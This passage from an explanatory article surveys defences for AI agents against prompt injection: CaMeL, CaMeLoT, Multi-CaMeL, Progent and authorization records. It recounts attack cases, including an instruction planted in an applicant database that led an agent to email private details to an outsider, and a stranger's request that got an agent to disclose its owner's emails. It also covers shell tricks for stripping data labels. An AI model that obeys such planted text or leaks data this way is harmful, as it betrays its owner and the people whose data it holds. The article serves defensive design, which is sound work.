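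CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's whole program before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from a company's network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT examines the possible paths through the program in advance and returns any path that breaks a rule to the planner for repair. CaMeLoT can't check facts that emerge only during the run, and because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

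Multi-CaMeL addresses a weakness that appears when agents delegate work. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent requested a summary of the database and put it into a message to a second agent, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the second treated the whole message as a trusted request, so its planner read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

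Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction and data, and lets the next planner read only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On AssetOpsBench, this reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. The method requires a clear chain of command, so it doesn't yet cover agents that talk as equals in a chat channel, as Ash and Flux did.

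### Tasks that depend on what the text says

An owner may ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list. The planner can't write a program for this without reading the list, and other people may be able to add to it. Undefended agents are also most vulnerable on such tasks. Ma and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more specific tasks.

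Progent can handle some of these tasks by asking for approval once the agent has read the list. Another option is to accept that the agent can't do them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks." That restriction is reasonable for a company's refund assistant, but people often install OpenClaw because they don't want to specify every step.

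A fixed plan can also go wrong without an attacker. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent had already written its whole program, so the program continued with the wrong data.

### False information and the wrong person

An email can cause harm without containing an instruction. If an owner asks an agent to pay an emailed bill, a forged one can supply the wrong amount. A policy can require a known recipient, but no label shows whether the amount is correct. People who pay bills face the same problem, and the same remedies help, such as checking unusual amounts with the supplier.

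CaMeL also treats the request given to its planner as trusted, whoever sends it. In most of the harmful cases in *Agents of Chaos*, somebody wrote to the agent directly. When Aditya Ratan Jannali asked Ash for its owner's emails, a CaMeL planner would have treated his message as a trusted request. A policy on who may read each email could still have stopped the disclosure, but only if the system had identified Jannali as the recipient.

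For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. The system checks both whenever the agent calls a tool. Jannali's request would fail the first check even though it contained no injection.

Someone has to write the policies behind such checks, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation, along with the risk that users tire of approving exceptions. Willison hopes that good default settings will cover most cases. A default can reasonably forbid sending private mail to unknown addresses, but it can't specify in advance which of an owner's friends may know about a medical appointment.

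### Shell commands

The shell is probably the hardest tool to fit into any of these designs. A tool that sends email has a recipient and a text, and a policy can check both. A shell command is a small program that can open many files, start other programs and contact a website, all in one line. Progent can search the command for forbidden patterns, but many differently written commands can have the same effect.

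Labels have a similar problem. If a command could have read any file on the machine, a cautious interpreter has to label its output as though it came from all of them, and the policy will then block most uses of that output. If the interpreter trusts the output instead, an attacker can use the shell to remove labels. A command could copy a private letter into a new file, and unless the file system also stores labels, the copy will have no label to restrict its use.

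Replacing the shell with narrower tools for common jobs, such as renaming files or running a particular backup, would make labels practical again. But the agent could no longer improvise, which is much of what makes a shell useful. An owner could also keep the shell for sessions that load no text from strangers, including old notes about that text, and give the agent only the narrow tools when it reads mail or replies to posts.
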